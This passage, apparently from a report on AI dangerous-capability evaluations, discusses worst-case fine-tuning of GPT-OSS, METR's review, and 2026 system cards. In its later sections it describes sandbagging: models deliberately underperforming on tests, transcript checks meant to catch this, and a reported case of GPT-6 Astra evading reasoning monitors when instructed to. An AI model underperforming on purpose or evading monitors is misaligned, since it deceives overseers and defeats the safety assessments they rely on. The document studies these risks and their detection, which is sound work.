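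The security challenges largely avoid this problem, since a program can check whether the model found the hidden text, however it did so, but they measure a narrow skill. The network exercises are closer to a real attack, but their networks are still simpler than a large company's systems. A model that can't complete these exercises is unlikely to carry out a real attack on its own. It might still help a skilled person carry one out, which the exercises did not measure.

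Most of the biology tests are harmless stand-ins for steps where a novice might get stuck. According to METR, o3 had already exceeded the expert baseline on three of the four tests, so the judgement that a model was below High depended heavily on the fourth, in which the model has to find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Partly on the reviewers' advice, OpenAI trained GPT-OSS specifically to get better at this task and added a second test based on unpublished material. The model stayed below the experts on both. These results are the strongest evidence in the study because the researchers concentrated their effort where success would most have changed the conclusion.

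It is less clear what score would have counted as dangerous. OpenAI gives two expert baselines for one biology test: 63% for a high-scoring individual and 80% for the experts' most common answers combined. Every model it tested beat the individual baseline but none beat the combined one, so whether the models had reached expert level on this test depends on which baseline is used.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including this one, which METR considers only partly addressed. The review was also narrow in scope, because OpenAI asked for suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. Outsiders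 therefore know more about how hard OpenAI tried than about how close the model came to the threshold.

### How long the result lasts

A better method could overturn the result of worst-case fine-tuning after the model is released. Yuan and Xie's puzzle-playing model, for example, learned far more from the same reward algorithm once it could see the current position. A comparable improvement in training or tools could let people get more capability from weights they had already downloaded.

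Redwood Research argues that a developer probably can't build a stand-in for the whole machine-learning research community. It recommends assessing a model under fixed conditions and repeating the tests as methods improve. If a later result is worse, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it. A developer that has released the model's weights can also repeat the tests, but can't recall the model.

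A developer can leave a safety margin for improvements in fine-tuning methods after release. If a fine-tuned model scores ten points below a threshold and better methods add five points a year, the margin lasts two years. By then, newer open models may have overtaken the old one, so an attacker would have little reason to use it. That would limit the additional harm from the original release, but open models in general would still become more capable.

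OpenAI's study makes a good case that the kind of attackers it described could not soon have raised GPT-OSS above o3's level with the methods it tested. The case is weaker for groups with much better data and for methods invented later. Without the thresholds, outsiders also can't fully check whether a model below o3's level is below High.

### Upper and lower bounds

An ordinary evaluation gives a lower bound on a model's capability. A model that solves 40% of a set of problems by sound methods can solve at least 40%, and might solve more with better prompts or tools. A risk assessment needs an upper bound, a level the model will not exceed in the circumstances that matter.

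OpenAI says that its biology tests of GPT-OSS used "maximum elicitation conditions" to find an upper bound on the model's capability, but that the model's security scores are probably lower bounds because better tools could raise them. Strictly, the same caution applies to the biology scores. Extra training raises a lower bound, and the result is a reasonable estimate of the upper bound only if the premises about attackers, tests and later methods hold.

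Some adjustments give an upper bound on a model's score, but only for one source of error. In some evaluations, OpenAI has counted refusals as successes. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and refuses 20. Counting the refusals as failures gives 50%, and counting them as successes gives 70%. If the model had answered those 20 questions and nothing else had changed, its score would have been between 50% and 70%. But better prompting might also have corrected some of the 30 wrong answers, which could have raised the score above 70%.

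A model's success on a test is easier to interpret than its failure. OpenAI says that a model reaches its "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the level above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. A claim that a model falls short of this threshold has to show that the testers tried hard enough, but that question doesn't arise once a model has clearly met it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, released in September 2026, met the Critical threshold.

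*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a capability is only a claim about the test set-up unless it states how the testers elicited the capability. This matters most for failures, because a reader who doesn't know the prompts, tools, number of attempts and training can't tell what the failure rules out.

### What developers reported in 2026

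Companies that keep their weights private face less risk from outsiders' fine-tuning, unless someone steals the model. They still have to account for refusals and for models that underperform. For its training-based check, Anthropic usually tests a helpful-only version, which is trained to comply with requests that the public model would refuse. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run an influence campaign on its own. This check resembles OpenAI's training against refusals, but it doesn't replace the second kind of training, which tried to make GPT-OSS as capable as possible in one field.

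Anthropic also draws conclusions by comparing models. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model did not advance beyond the company's most capable one. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not novel ones. It argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the level for novel weapons.

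This kind of comparison is only as reliable as the assessment of the earlier model. If the testers failed to elicit an ability in Mythos 5.1, they may have missed it in Opus 5.5 for the same reason. Persistent weaknesses are better evidence than a low total score because they show what further elicitation would have to overcome. A developer can then train the model to correct a specific weakness, as OpenAI did with laboratory mistakes, and see whether it remains.

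To assess a model's ability to do AI research, Anthropic relies partly on evidence from its own work. It reports that Opus 5.5 is far from replacing its researchers and that it has not measured a lasting doubling of the pace of development due to AI. It says outside tests were consistent with this. Everyday use is a demanding form of elicitation here because staff have every reason to get as much useful work as they can from the model. Redwood Research similarly argues that a model hiding its research ability in general would have to keep it hidden while many engineers tried to improve the model. Everyday use doesn't test dangerous skills that nobody needs at work.

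Another check is to search test transcripts for signs that a model held back. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of having another model read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from dangerous-capability tests, looking for refusals, deliberate mistakes or thoughts of either. *Sandbagging*, an online summary, describes a similar check on Claude Mythos Preview, which used 403 transcripts from the final model and 597 from a helpful-only version.

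Even if such a check found nothing, the model could still underperform on one important test while its overall rate of underperformance stayed low. If one transcript in 1,000 came from that test, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would include none from it about 37% of the time. Redwood also warns that helpful-only training may not remove underperformance confined to a few tasks, although it is good at removing habits that appear across many, such as an aversion to harmful requests.

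When Redwood wrote its analysis, it thought models could not yet underperform in such a targeted way, in which case prompting a helpful-only version would be enough. That assumption is harder to defend for newer models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught by monitors that read its reasoning. The researchers had told it to evade the monitors, so this is evidence of an ability rather than a tendency. OpenAI later added to the card that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in all settings.

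Reading transcripts is therefore a weak basis for concluding that a model lacks a dangerous skill. Fine-tuning on the relevant tasks doesn't depend on the model revealing its reasons, and it worked on every model in the auditing game that was concealing a skill. Developers who never intend to publish their weights also have a reason to use it.
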